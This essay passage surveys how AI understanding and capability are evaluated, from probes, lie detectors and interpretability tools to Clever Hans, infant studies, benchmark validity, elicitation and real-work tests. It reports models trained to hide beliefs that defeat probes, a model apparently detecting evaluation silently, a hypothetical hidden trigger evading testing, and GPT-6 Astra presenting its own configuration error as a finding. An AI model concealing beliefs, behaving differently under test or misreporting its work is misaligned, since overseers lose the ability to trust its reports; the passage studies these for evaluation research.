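Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to hide particular beliefs, after confirming from their written reasoning that they held those beliefs. Both probes did much worse on these models. A detector that used the written reasoning was still right about 82% of the time, averaged over lies and honest answers, partly because the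 check favoured beliefs that show up in written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

A linear probe's failure to find information is weak evidence that the information is missing. In the table, a statement contains "not" exactly when its two activations have opposite signs, but no linear probe can detect this, because no straight line separates the two negated statements from the other two. A more flexible probe could, but it would also be better at working out things that the model itself never computes, so its success is weak evidence that the model uses the information.

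### What researchers now pursue

For years, some interpretability researchers hoped to explain everything a network does in terms of its components. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from this ambition towards practical problems whose solutions it could test. Anthropic's team made a similar change. It used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks, and now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It wants to detect unwanted intentions that a model doesn't write down and to find out why models misbehave. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

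One reason to look inside models is that what they write is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect activations directly. People investigating a harmful action by a model also often need to know what the model was taking into account at the time, which its messages may not reveal.

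Some newer tools describe activations in words. One of them, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as an early result, that an improved version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more often than the original does.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so a description has to preserve information about them.

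This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. In principle, the two copies could develop a code whose words don't mean what a human reader takes them to mean. Even an accurate description might mention information that the model never uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

Anthropic used these descriptions while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would elsewhere, and someone who reads only its answers may be unable to tell.

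## The view that controlled tests of behaviour are enough

Psychologists who study infants and animals can't ask them what they know, and can learn little about it from their brains. They have still found out a good deal by designing experiments in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. Some researchers think the same method would work for language models. They look for success that continues after an experimenter has removed the easier ways of succeeding, because they don't think one impressive performance proves much.

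### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

In 1904 a Mr von Osten was showing visitors his horse, Clever Hans, in a Berlin courtyard. Hans seemed to do sums, read, name musical notes and know the calendar. He answered strangers even when von Osten was away, which made fraud unlikely. That September a commission of thirteen men reported that they had found no tricks. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think, although the commission had not said so.

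The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments he describes in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). His main control was to ask questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. In the addition test, for example, von Osten whispered one number to the horse and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst mixed these questions with ordinary ones, so that tiredness couldn't explain Hans's failures.

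| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The results in the middle column had convinced the public, but they are very weak evidence that the horse could read. A horse that could read and a horse that took cues from the questioner would both do well on those questions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Only the results in the last column distinguish between the two explanations.

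Pfungst still had to find the cue. With large blinders on, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Pfungst then watched von Osten and noticed that he bent forward very slightly after asking a question and jerked his head up slightly when the horse reached the right number. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements, but Hans started tapping at the first and stopped at the second.

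To confirm this, Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward, and Hans kept tapping until Pfungst straightened up at 14. When Pfungst moved a moment late, Hans pulled back a hoof that was already coming down. Spectators had taken this for the horse correcting his own mistake.

Two of the tests show how easily a control can fail. Hans gave the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner hadn't worked out, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those four. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, so in his own experiment he blocked the sound in various ways and predicted that the horse would fail. Hans got 95% of those questions wrong, always by tapping too many times. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans often answered correctly. Von Osten presumably failed to raise his head in time because he expected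 a wrong answer.

People can cue a chatbot in much the same way. A user who knows the answer and asks "Are you sure?" only after a mistake tells the model which replies to change.

Pfungst used only behavioural tests to find out how the horse Hans produced his answers. This is the best argument for the view that behaviour is enough, because it shows that experiments can identify a process as well as expose a false claim. But such experiments depend on someone thinking of the right explanation to test, and a commission of thirteen had missed the one Pfungst tested.

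### Helpers, hinderers and a bouncing circle

In 2007 J. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of 6 and 10 months a puppet play with wooden shapes. A circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and kept sliding down. In one scene a second shape pushed it to the top, and in the other a third shape pushed it to the bottom. When an experimenter offered infants these two shapes, most reached for the one that had helped. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties.

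Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the circle bounced up and down when it reached the top. Perhaps infants simply liked the shape that appeared in the same scene as the bouncing. To find out, they changed when the circle bounced, using 16 new infants for each version:

| When the circle bounced | Chose the helper | Chose the hinderer |
|---|---|---|
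| After being helped | 12 | 4 |
| After being hindered | 4 | 12 |
| Both times | 8 | 8 |

If infants had been judging kindness, they should have preferred the helper in every row. If they had been choosing at random, at least 12 of 16 would have picked a given shape only about 4% of the time. Scarf and colleagues also guarded against the Clever Hans problem. Parents closed their eyes during the choice, and the experimenter who held out the shapes didn't know which one was the helper.

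In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) argued that infants may not have understood that Scarf's climber was trying to get anywhere, because it did not look towards its goal. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the original study with Hamlin's advice, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper. A much larger attempt in 37 laboratories also found no significant preference. But Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that infants watching by video call looked more at helpers, and they cite analyses of the combined studies in which the preference for helpers remains.

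After nearly twenty years, the question is still open. Controlled experiments can be slow to settle a dispute, particularly when each one has only a few participants. But they showed early on that the original result had a second explanation, and researchers on both sides could say what observation would count against their view. Experiments on a language model are far quicker because they don't require recruiting infants, and the same model can take thousands of versions of a test.

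### Mitchell's six principles

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that AI researchers rarely test each other's claims in this way. Her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* proposes six principles taken from research on infants and animals. She also published them in *AI Magazine* as *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). To see what each principle would change, suppose a test asks a model to read railway timetables and say which train to catch to reach a city by noon, and the model gets 88% of the questions right.

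1. Watch for your own tendency to see machines as human. A person who can plan a journey with two changes can certainly tell which of two times is later. The tester shouldn't assume this of a model, and should include the easy questions too.
2. Doubt the hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations. If the right train is usually the last one listed before noon, a model could succeed by always choosing that row. The tester should add slow trains that leave before noon but arrive after it.
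3. Invent new variations. The tester could use made-up cities, or a day divided into ten hours. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did something similar with puzzles about the alphabet, by putting the letters in a new order, which troubled the GPT models they tested much more than it troubled people.
4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers. The tester can ask the model to state its rule, then check whether the rule predicts its answers to further questions, including the wrong ones.
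5. Separate competence from performance. Young infants don't search for a toy under a cloth, but this may be because they forget it or can't coordinate the movements, and not because they think it has stopped existing. If the model fails with a photograph of the timetable, the tester should try the same timetable as text.
6. Study the failures, and publish results that disappoint. The 12% of wrong answers might all involve trains that run past midnight, which would suggest that the model treats 00:15 as earlier than 23:50 on the same night.

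The second principle matters most, and it is also the hardest to follow, because there is no set procedure for finding the alternative explanations. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated rule is also just text and may not describe what the model did. Checking the rule against new answers helps, because a rule that predicts them is useful even if the model works in some other way.

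### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a spelling test given orally in a noisy room may partly measure hearing. Tests named after general abilities are especially likely to have this problem. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Mitchell warns against confusing success on such a benchmark with having the ability it is named after.

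*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each one. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty in their scores.

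If a model gets 80 of 100 independent questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A second model that scores 85% on another set of 100 may therefore have done better only by chance.

In 27.0% of the papers, the researchers at least partly used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it would handle awkward numbers.

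When two experts coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, and the sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. A benchmark may also be good even if its paper doesn't defend it, but the review does show that readers often can't tell whether it is.

Even a carefully designed test can fail. In the early 2010s the computer scientist Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Because the two sentences are otherwise identical, Levesque hoped that a machine would need to know something about objects and containers to answer correctly.

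By the end of that decade, language models were answering about 90% of the questions correctly, but few researchers concluded that they had acquired common sense. Systems could answer some of the questions from word associations alone. One describes a tree that crashes through a roof, then says either "Now I have to get it repaired" or "Now I have to get it removed". People often write about repairing roofs and removing trees, so a system can work out what "it" refers to in both versions without using the story. A simple control is to delete the first sentence and see if the system can still say whether somebody would repair a tree or a roof, which would show that it didn't need the story to answer.

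Only a minority of the questions have this flaw, so it can't explain the whole score. But the questions had also been public for years, and developers had trained models on thousands of similar ones. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, studied how well such tests predict the broader ability to work out what words refer to. Language models beat older systems on the standard tests, but often failed after slight changes that wouldn't confuse a person. Designers of hard questions tend to assume that a system which can answer them can also handle the ordinary cases, as people usually can. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, an earlier paper that became part of Porada's thesis, tested this assumption.

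### Why looking inside still requires behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods can't avoid the difficulties of testing behaviour, even though people who prefer to examine a model's activations may feel that those difficulties support their side. They argue that researchers need to know what a system does in a range of situations before they can say what its parts are for.

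They borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and scientists had studied their responses by applying signals to the whole body. When the scientists watched fish catching prey, they realised that prey produces a signal over only a small area, while signals over the whole body mostly come from other fish. They then applied the narrower signals and found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that the earlier experiments would have missed.

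Friedman and Duede's main argument concerns belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes believing something from accepting it, where accepting means treating it as true for some purpose. The organiser of a school fair may think there is a 30% chance of rain but order a tent and plan as if it will rain. She accepts that it will rain without believing it.

Suppose a user tells a model to prepare a budget on the assumption that last year's sales were 5,000. The model uses the figure throughout and draws consistent conclusions from it. A probe for truth might well classify "Sales were 5,000" as true whether the model believed the figure or had only accepted it for the budget. In either case the information is present, fits with the model's other conclusions and affects what it writes, so the usual conditions for an internal belief don't distinguish belief from acceptance.

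Changing the situation can separate them, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across purposes, while acceptance depends on the purpose:

| What the tester changes | If the model believes the figure | If it only accepts the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the budget exercise and asks what sales really were | Still says 5,000 | Says it doesn't know |
| Continues the exercise but shows good evidence that sales were 3,000 | Stops relying on 5,000, or objects to it | Goes on using 5,000 for the budget |

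Friedman and Duede also suggest changing the practical stakes, for instance by asking the model to hire staff based on the figure. A model that had only accepted the figure might then refuse to rely on it. This test is less decisive by itself, because someone who is 95% sure of something will also check it again when a mistake would have serious consequences. A tester should therefore vary the evidence and the purpose as well as the stakes.

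A defender of probes could record activations in all these situations and train a new probe to distinguish belief from acceptance. Friedman and Duede allow that this might be possible, but say that working out the right examples would be a research project in itself. Researchers would also have to label each example as belief or acceptance, and they could only do so from how the model behaved. This is a strong reason to think internal methods depend on behaviour, but it doesn't show that behaviour is enough. Friedman and Duede don't claim that it does, since they expect internal methods to produce important results too.

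They recommend what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests. A system would almost certainly fail a severe test of a hypothesis if the hypothesis were false, so the bottom number in the likelihood ratio is very small. They accept that even a severe test supports a conclusion only about the kind of situation it was run in.

### Differences that no experiment could reveal

Block's lookup-table machine would pass any test of conversation, however well controlled, so better experiments don't answer his argument about what intelligence is.

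In real systems, however, a difference in process usually leads to different behaviour on some inputs. Any method that needs fewer resources than a complete table will fail in some cases, as Hans's did when he couldn't see the questioner. Even Grzankowski's two mortgage models, which reject the same applicants for different reasons, would probably give different results for an applicant who had the irrelevant property but wasn't Hispanic, and a tester can invent such an applicant.

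Some differences in how systems work never affect their output. Two programs may sort a list by different methods and always produce the same order, and a person who wants a sorted list has no reason to care which one is used, except for speed. A difference that affected no behaviour in any circumstances couldn't make a system more dangerous or less useful. It could still matter to someone who believes that what we owe a machine depends on whether it really thinks.

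In practice, testers see only a small part of what a system would do. A model might behave normally unless a message contains one particular ten-digit number. There are 10^10 such numbers, so a million random tests would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test raises the same problem. In both cases the difference would show only in behaviour that the tester does not see. Controlled tests can therefore support claims about conditions that a tester can reproduce and sample. Where a model's behaviour might depend on a rare trigger or on detecting the test, examining its internals may be the only practical way to find out.

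### A checklist for a well-controlled test

These points combine several of Bean and colleagues' recommendations with the lessons of the older experiments:

- Define the ability before writing any questions, and say which parts of it the test leaves out.
- List the easiest ways to pass without the ability, and for each one include questions on which it would give the wrong answer.
- Write new questions, search for close copies in public sources, and keep some questions unpublished for later use.
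- Make sure that neither the prompt nor the person asking gives the answer away, and fix any follow-up questions in advance.
- Test supporting skills separately, such as reading the format or following the instructions.
- Choose questions that represent the whole range the claim covers, easy ones included.
- Repeat each question with changed wording, and report the number of questions and the uncertainty in the score.
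- Give people the same questions under the same conditions.
- Sort the errors by type, and check whether they come from the ability itself or from something else.
- Publish enough detail for someone who doubts the result to repeat the test with controls of their own.

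## The view that capability needs no verdict on understanding

A hospital that wants a model to sort its incoming letters needs to know how often the model would send one to the wrong department. It can find this out without deciding whether the model understands the letters. People who take this approach treat capability as a separate question from understanding, with its own evidence. They still need a definition of capability that allows for a model failing or succeeding by luck.

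Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. To say that somebody can swim means, roughly, that she would swim if she tried, so she has the ability even while sitting on the beach. They propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a weaker sense than the usual one, which suggests effort or will. For them, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. A good explanation predicts what would have happened if things had been different, so a tester can check it by changing the question. The output should change if the change to the question matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't.

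One example is adding two-digit numbers. A model answers 57 when asked "What is 23 + 34?" The tester then changes 23 to 24, and separately rewords the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the model is adding, it should answer 58 to the changed problem and 57 to the reworded one.

Suppose the prompt begins "Whatever I ask, output 57". The model answers 57 again, but it would give the same answer if 23 became 24. Or suppose the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question is. The model might pick 57, but it would probably pick something else if the tester reworded the question. It isn't trying to add in either case, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can. A model can also try and fail. If it answers 56, and then 57 when 23 becomes 24, it is probably adding and making a mistake.

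Taken literally, this test is too easy to pass, because a model that multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them would also change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when the wording changed. As with Clever Hans, the tester has to think of the rival explanation and find a case that distinguishes the two explanations. Replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35 would work here, because the sum is still 57 but the product falls from 782 to 770.

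The test doesn't suit every task either. Almost any change to a sentence changes its correct translation, so someone testing translation has little to hold constant. The test also can't distinguish capabilities that never differ in behaviour. Harding and Sharadin suggest that "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words occur together may be two such capabilities, so their test can show that a model adds or translates without settling whether it "genuinely" understands meaning.

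### Reliability and background conditions

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any answer a language model could, including a correct proof. Hardly anyone would say that UNIFORM can prove theorems, which is why their definition of capability requires reliable success.

An account of capability also has to allow for bad conditions. Someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may still make mistakes in a badly lit room. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method used to choose each token from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

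Kevin could also get every vase right because he had memorised these particular vases, or because the forgeries happened to be in the worst condition and he judged by that. An auctioneer who sold only the vases Kevin had memorised could still sensibly employ him, because he can identify the forgeries among those vases even though he can't do so for vases in general.

This example applies the whole procedure to addition, with invented results. The tester draws 200 questions at random from the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and asks each one using two different prompts. She changes the numbers and the wording to find out which replies were attempts at adding, and sets aside the rest.

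| Prompt | Attempts at adding | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 150 of 200 | 141 (94%) |
| Two worked examples, then the question | 196 of 200 | 194 (99%) |

If she counts 98% as reliable, the second row shows that the model can add two-digit numbers. She can use the first row to estimate how well the model will do when users type only the question.

Setting replies aside is risky, because a tester who dismissed every wrong answer as "not really trying" would conclude that all models can do everything. Harding and Sharadin therefore ask testers to fix the rule for excluding replies in advance, and they distrust results when few attempts remain. A model with a true success rate of 74% would still get ten correct answers in ten attempts about one time in twenty.

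Their definition also has a problem when a model never tries a task. Suppose developers trained a model so that no prompt could get it to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training removed the ability. One repair they mention is to require that the model could reach the result through some action it is reasonably likely to take. For decisions about safety, they also recommend reporting how often a model tries, since people care about its likely behavior as well as its abilities.

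### Getting the best performance without supplying it

Because a capability depends on what a model can do under the best conditions, testers have to look for those conditions, a process called elicitation. A model that fails to find the error in a small company's accounts might find it under better conditions.

The tester would probably start with the prompt. She could explain the task more clearly or show the model two solved cases. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, solved cases mainly make the model more likely to try the right task. Asking the model to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed once it tries.

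Next she could give the model tools, such as a spreadsheet and a program for opening the company's files. She could also allow more time and more attempts, and have a second copy of the model criticise each answer before the first copy revises it.

Finally, she could train the model further on some accounts with known errors. Strictly speaking, Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model, but if it succeeds after very little extra training, they take this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes the tasks a model solves only some of the time as the frontier of its learning, which suggests that such training is likely to help with those tasks.

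At every stage the tester may supply the skill she is testing for. If she writes "look carefully at March" in the prompt, she has told the model roughly where the error is. The spreadsheet may contain a formula that flags totals that don't match. If she reads twenty answers and picks the right one, she has done the checking herself. After training on thousands of similar accounts, the model may have learned to find errors that it couldn't find before.

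Someone who knows the sum of two numbers can make a program that guesses at random look as if it can add, by picking out its correct answer. The sum of two two-digit numbers is between 20 and 198, so there are 179 possible answers. If the program guessed among them 1,000 times, it would have a 99.6% chance of being right at least once.

A useful control is to give the same help to a system that lacks the skill. If random guessing with the same prompts, tools and number of tries does nearly as well, the help explains the result. Testers can also make the claim about the whole system, including the help. "The model can find such errors with this spreadsheet" may be true, and may be all the company needs to know, even if the model can't find them without it.

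### Once in a hundred and ninety-nine times in a hundred

People often say that a model "can" do something without saying how often. Suppose one model succeeds at a task on 1% of attempts and another on 99%, and that each attempt is independent of the others:

| | 1% success rate | 99% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a single attempt | 1% | 99% |
| Succeeds at least once in 100 attempts | 63% | Practically certain |
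| Succeeds 20 times in a row | 1 in 10^40 | 82% |

The first model needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Nobody could use it to answer customers' questions. The second could answer most of them, but it would still have an 18% chance of failing a 20-step job in which every step had to be right.

An average of 1% can also come from two different patterns. A model might solve every question on 1% of its attempts, or it might always solve one question in a hundred and never solve the rest. More attempts help only with the first pattern. Testers can tell the two apart by asking each question several times, as Kelly and colleagues did, and reporting results for each question separately.

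Even a low success rate is useful when checking an answer costs much less than finding one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds, each attempt costs 10 cents, and an automatic check costs 1 cent. One success then costs about $11 on average. If an expert had to check each attempt at a cost of $50, it would cost about $5,000.

A real example from biology has a higher success rate. According to Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed, or about 11%, attached to their targets in laboratory tests. A researcher who needs one working protein can test a batch and keep what works. A doctor couldn't accept a similar success rate from a model recommending treatments, because patients would suffer from the failures.

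The checker has to be accurate as well as easy to run. If a model succeeds once in 100 tries, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, then in 100 tries it will accept about one correct answer and one wrong one. An accepted answer therefore has only about an even chance of being right.

### Measuring what people would accept

Some researchers now test models on jobs whose results matter in themselves. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring redrawn with a differently shaped stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two kinds of gold. The AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The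 agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index has 240 projects, so the standard error of the highest score is only about 3 percentage points, which is too small for chance to explain the rise.

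Better elicitation may explain part of the improvement. By the time the Center for AI Safety tested Fable 5, it was giving each model a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It normally allowed $50 per project but raised this to $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. It also used a critic agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would, because agents tended to accept their first version too readily. A company deciding whether to use such a system cares about the combined result, but measuring how much the models alone have improved would require running the older ones with the same tools and critic.

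The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The human judges had accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the automated judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it to discover this, and current agents are weak at that. So a customer can't cheaply generate many versions of a project and let another AI pick the good one.

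Epoch AI, a research group, has tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic and planning a research project. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results on what they would check in a colleague's work.

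The two leading models met 65% of those items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. For example, in a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. However, Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Staff now partly automate that step.

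The November round compared newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. The 17-point gap is a good reason not to choose a model by its benchmark index alone. It is weaker evidence about how the two models would compare at other organisations, because Epoch tested only a few of its own tasks and graded them by its own standards.

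These tests measure what a model does by itself. Harding and Sharadin point out that what a person can do with a model is a separate question. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may lack the manual skill to follow good advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Assigning people at random to work with or without a model makes the groups alike on average in other ways, so a large difference in results would probably come from the model.

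Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedures. Yet access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A high score on a written test is therefore poor evidence of what a beginner will achieve with the model. The models may still have helped a little, since a trial of this size can miss a modest effect. Current models are also much stronger.

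### Predicting failures without an explanation

A critic may say that a success rate is of limited use unless we know how the model succeeds. Suppose two models both add about 99% of two-digit pairs correctly. One makes occasional slips at random, while the other always fails when the first number is 57. A shop that used the second model to add up bills would overcharge or undercharge whenever a £57 lamp was the first of two items on the bill. Nobody could predict this from the overall score, but someone who knew how the model worked might have.

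The usual reply is that the shop should test the model on a random sample of its own bills. If the shop sells many of those lamps, the sample will include them and reveal the failures. If the model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen bills, its error rate on bills of that kind is very probably below 1%, whatever method it uses.

Some experimental evidence supports using varied tests in this way. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 versions of BERT, each trained to classify product reviews as positive or negative. All 100 did about equally well on the kind of reviews they had trained on. The researchers also tested each version on eight narrower skills, and the results helped to predict which versions would do better on reviews from other domains. But versions that were better at a particular skill were sometimes worse elsewhere. BERT is also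 far smaller and less versatile than current models.

Sampling also corrects guesses about capability that are based on what people find difficult. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken the professionals longer. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Someone who assumed that short jobs were safe to hand over would therefore make expensive mistakes, and a trial on a few jobs of each kind would prevent many of them.

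Deciding which tasks to sample is harder. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. On Epoch's office tasks, however, Fable 5.2 was well ahead of it. Rankings can differ even between one organisation's benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. Results also depend on the difficulty of the task. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the basic setting and 17% at the hardest.

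So wide sampling predicts well when the sample resembles the work to come. It helps to report results separately for groups of similar questions, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* does. Grouping the questions by price would have exposed the problem with 57. From a sample we can estimate how often a model will fail, but we usually can't tell which of tomorrow's answers will be wrong. The sample is also little help once the work changes, for example when the shop starts selling a £57 lamp after the test.

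An explanation of the model's method could fill both gaps, so the critic is right that one would be worth having, but it wouldn't have to settle whether the model understands addition. A shopkeeper who learns that the model misreads 57 knows which bills to check by hand. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of evidence, since they say finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model.

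## Does success carry over to changed and new problems?

A success rate from this year's work predicts next year's only if the work stays much the same. To find out what happens when it changes, researchers alter a question that a model can already answer, or ask one that nobody has ever answered. The six views lead to different expectations:

| View | If someone alters a familiar question | If nobody has ever answered the question |
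|---|---|---|
| The process matters | A system that looks up answers fails once the change affects the answer | Stored answers don't help, so success points to another process |
| Conversation is evidence | A system with a general capacity loses little | It still succeeds fairly often |
| Text can't give meaning | Bender and Koller expect trouble where familiar word patterns run out, but Searle's argument predicts nothing | The same |
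| The evidence is inside | A general circuit still works, but a stored association doesn't | Only general procedures help |
| Controlled tests are enough | No forecast, but a large drop counts against the claimed skill | Success rules out recall |
| Capability is separate | The altered question is another task with its own success rate | One success shows that the model can do it, but not how often |

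The results matter most to people who disagree about how much of a model's success is recall.

### Early experiments: adding in base nine

The first well-known experiments of this kind are dated, since they used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the general method for each the same. One task was addition in unusual number bases. In base nine, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 48, you start with 6 + 8, which is fourteen, or one nine and five. You write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, so the answer is 85, instead of 84 as in base ten.

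Each model got 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. Because a model might fail simply by not following the instruction about the base, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number that comes next after a given one. This requires knowing how the base works but hardly any arithmetic. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, had these results:

| Base | Next number correct | Sums correct | Sums correct after 16 worked examples |
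|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 usually got the rules of base 9 right but most of the sums wrong. It did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so they appear more often in text. This suggests that GPT-4's skill at a kind of sum depended partly on how often that kind appeared in its training text.

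But GPT-4 wasn't only reciting. Its score of 39% is too high for that, though too low for a fully general method. By comparison, an early version of Claude was right about 99% of the time in base ten and 1% in base nine, which is roughly what one would expect from a model that only knew base-ten sums. (It also failed the next-number question more than half the time in base nine, so it may not have followed the instruction.) Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. Worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base nine (last column), so the first test underestimated what it could do.

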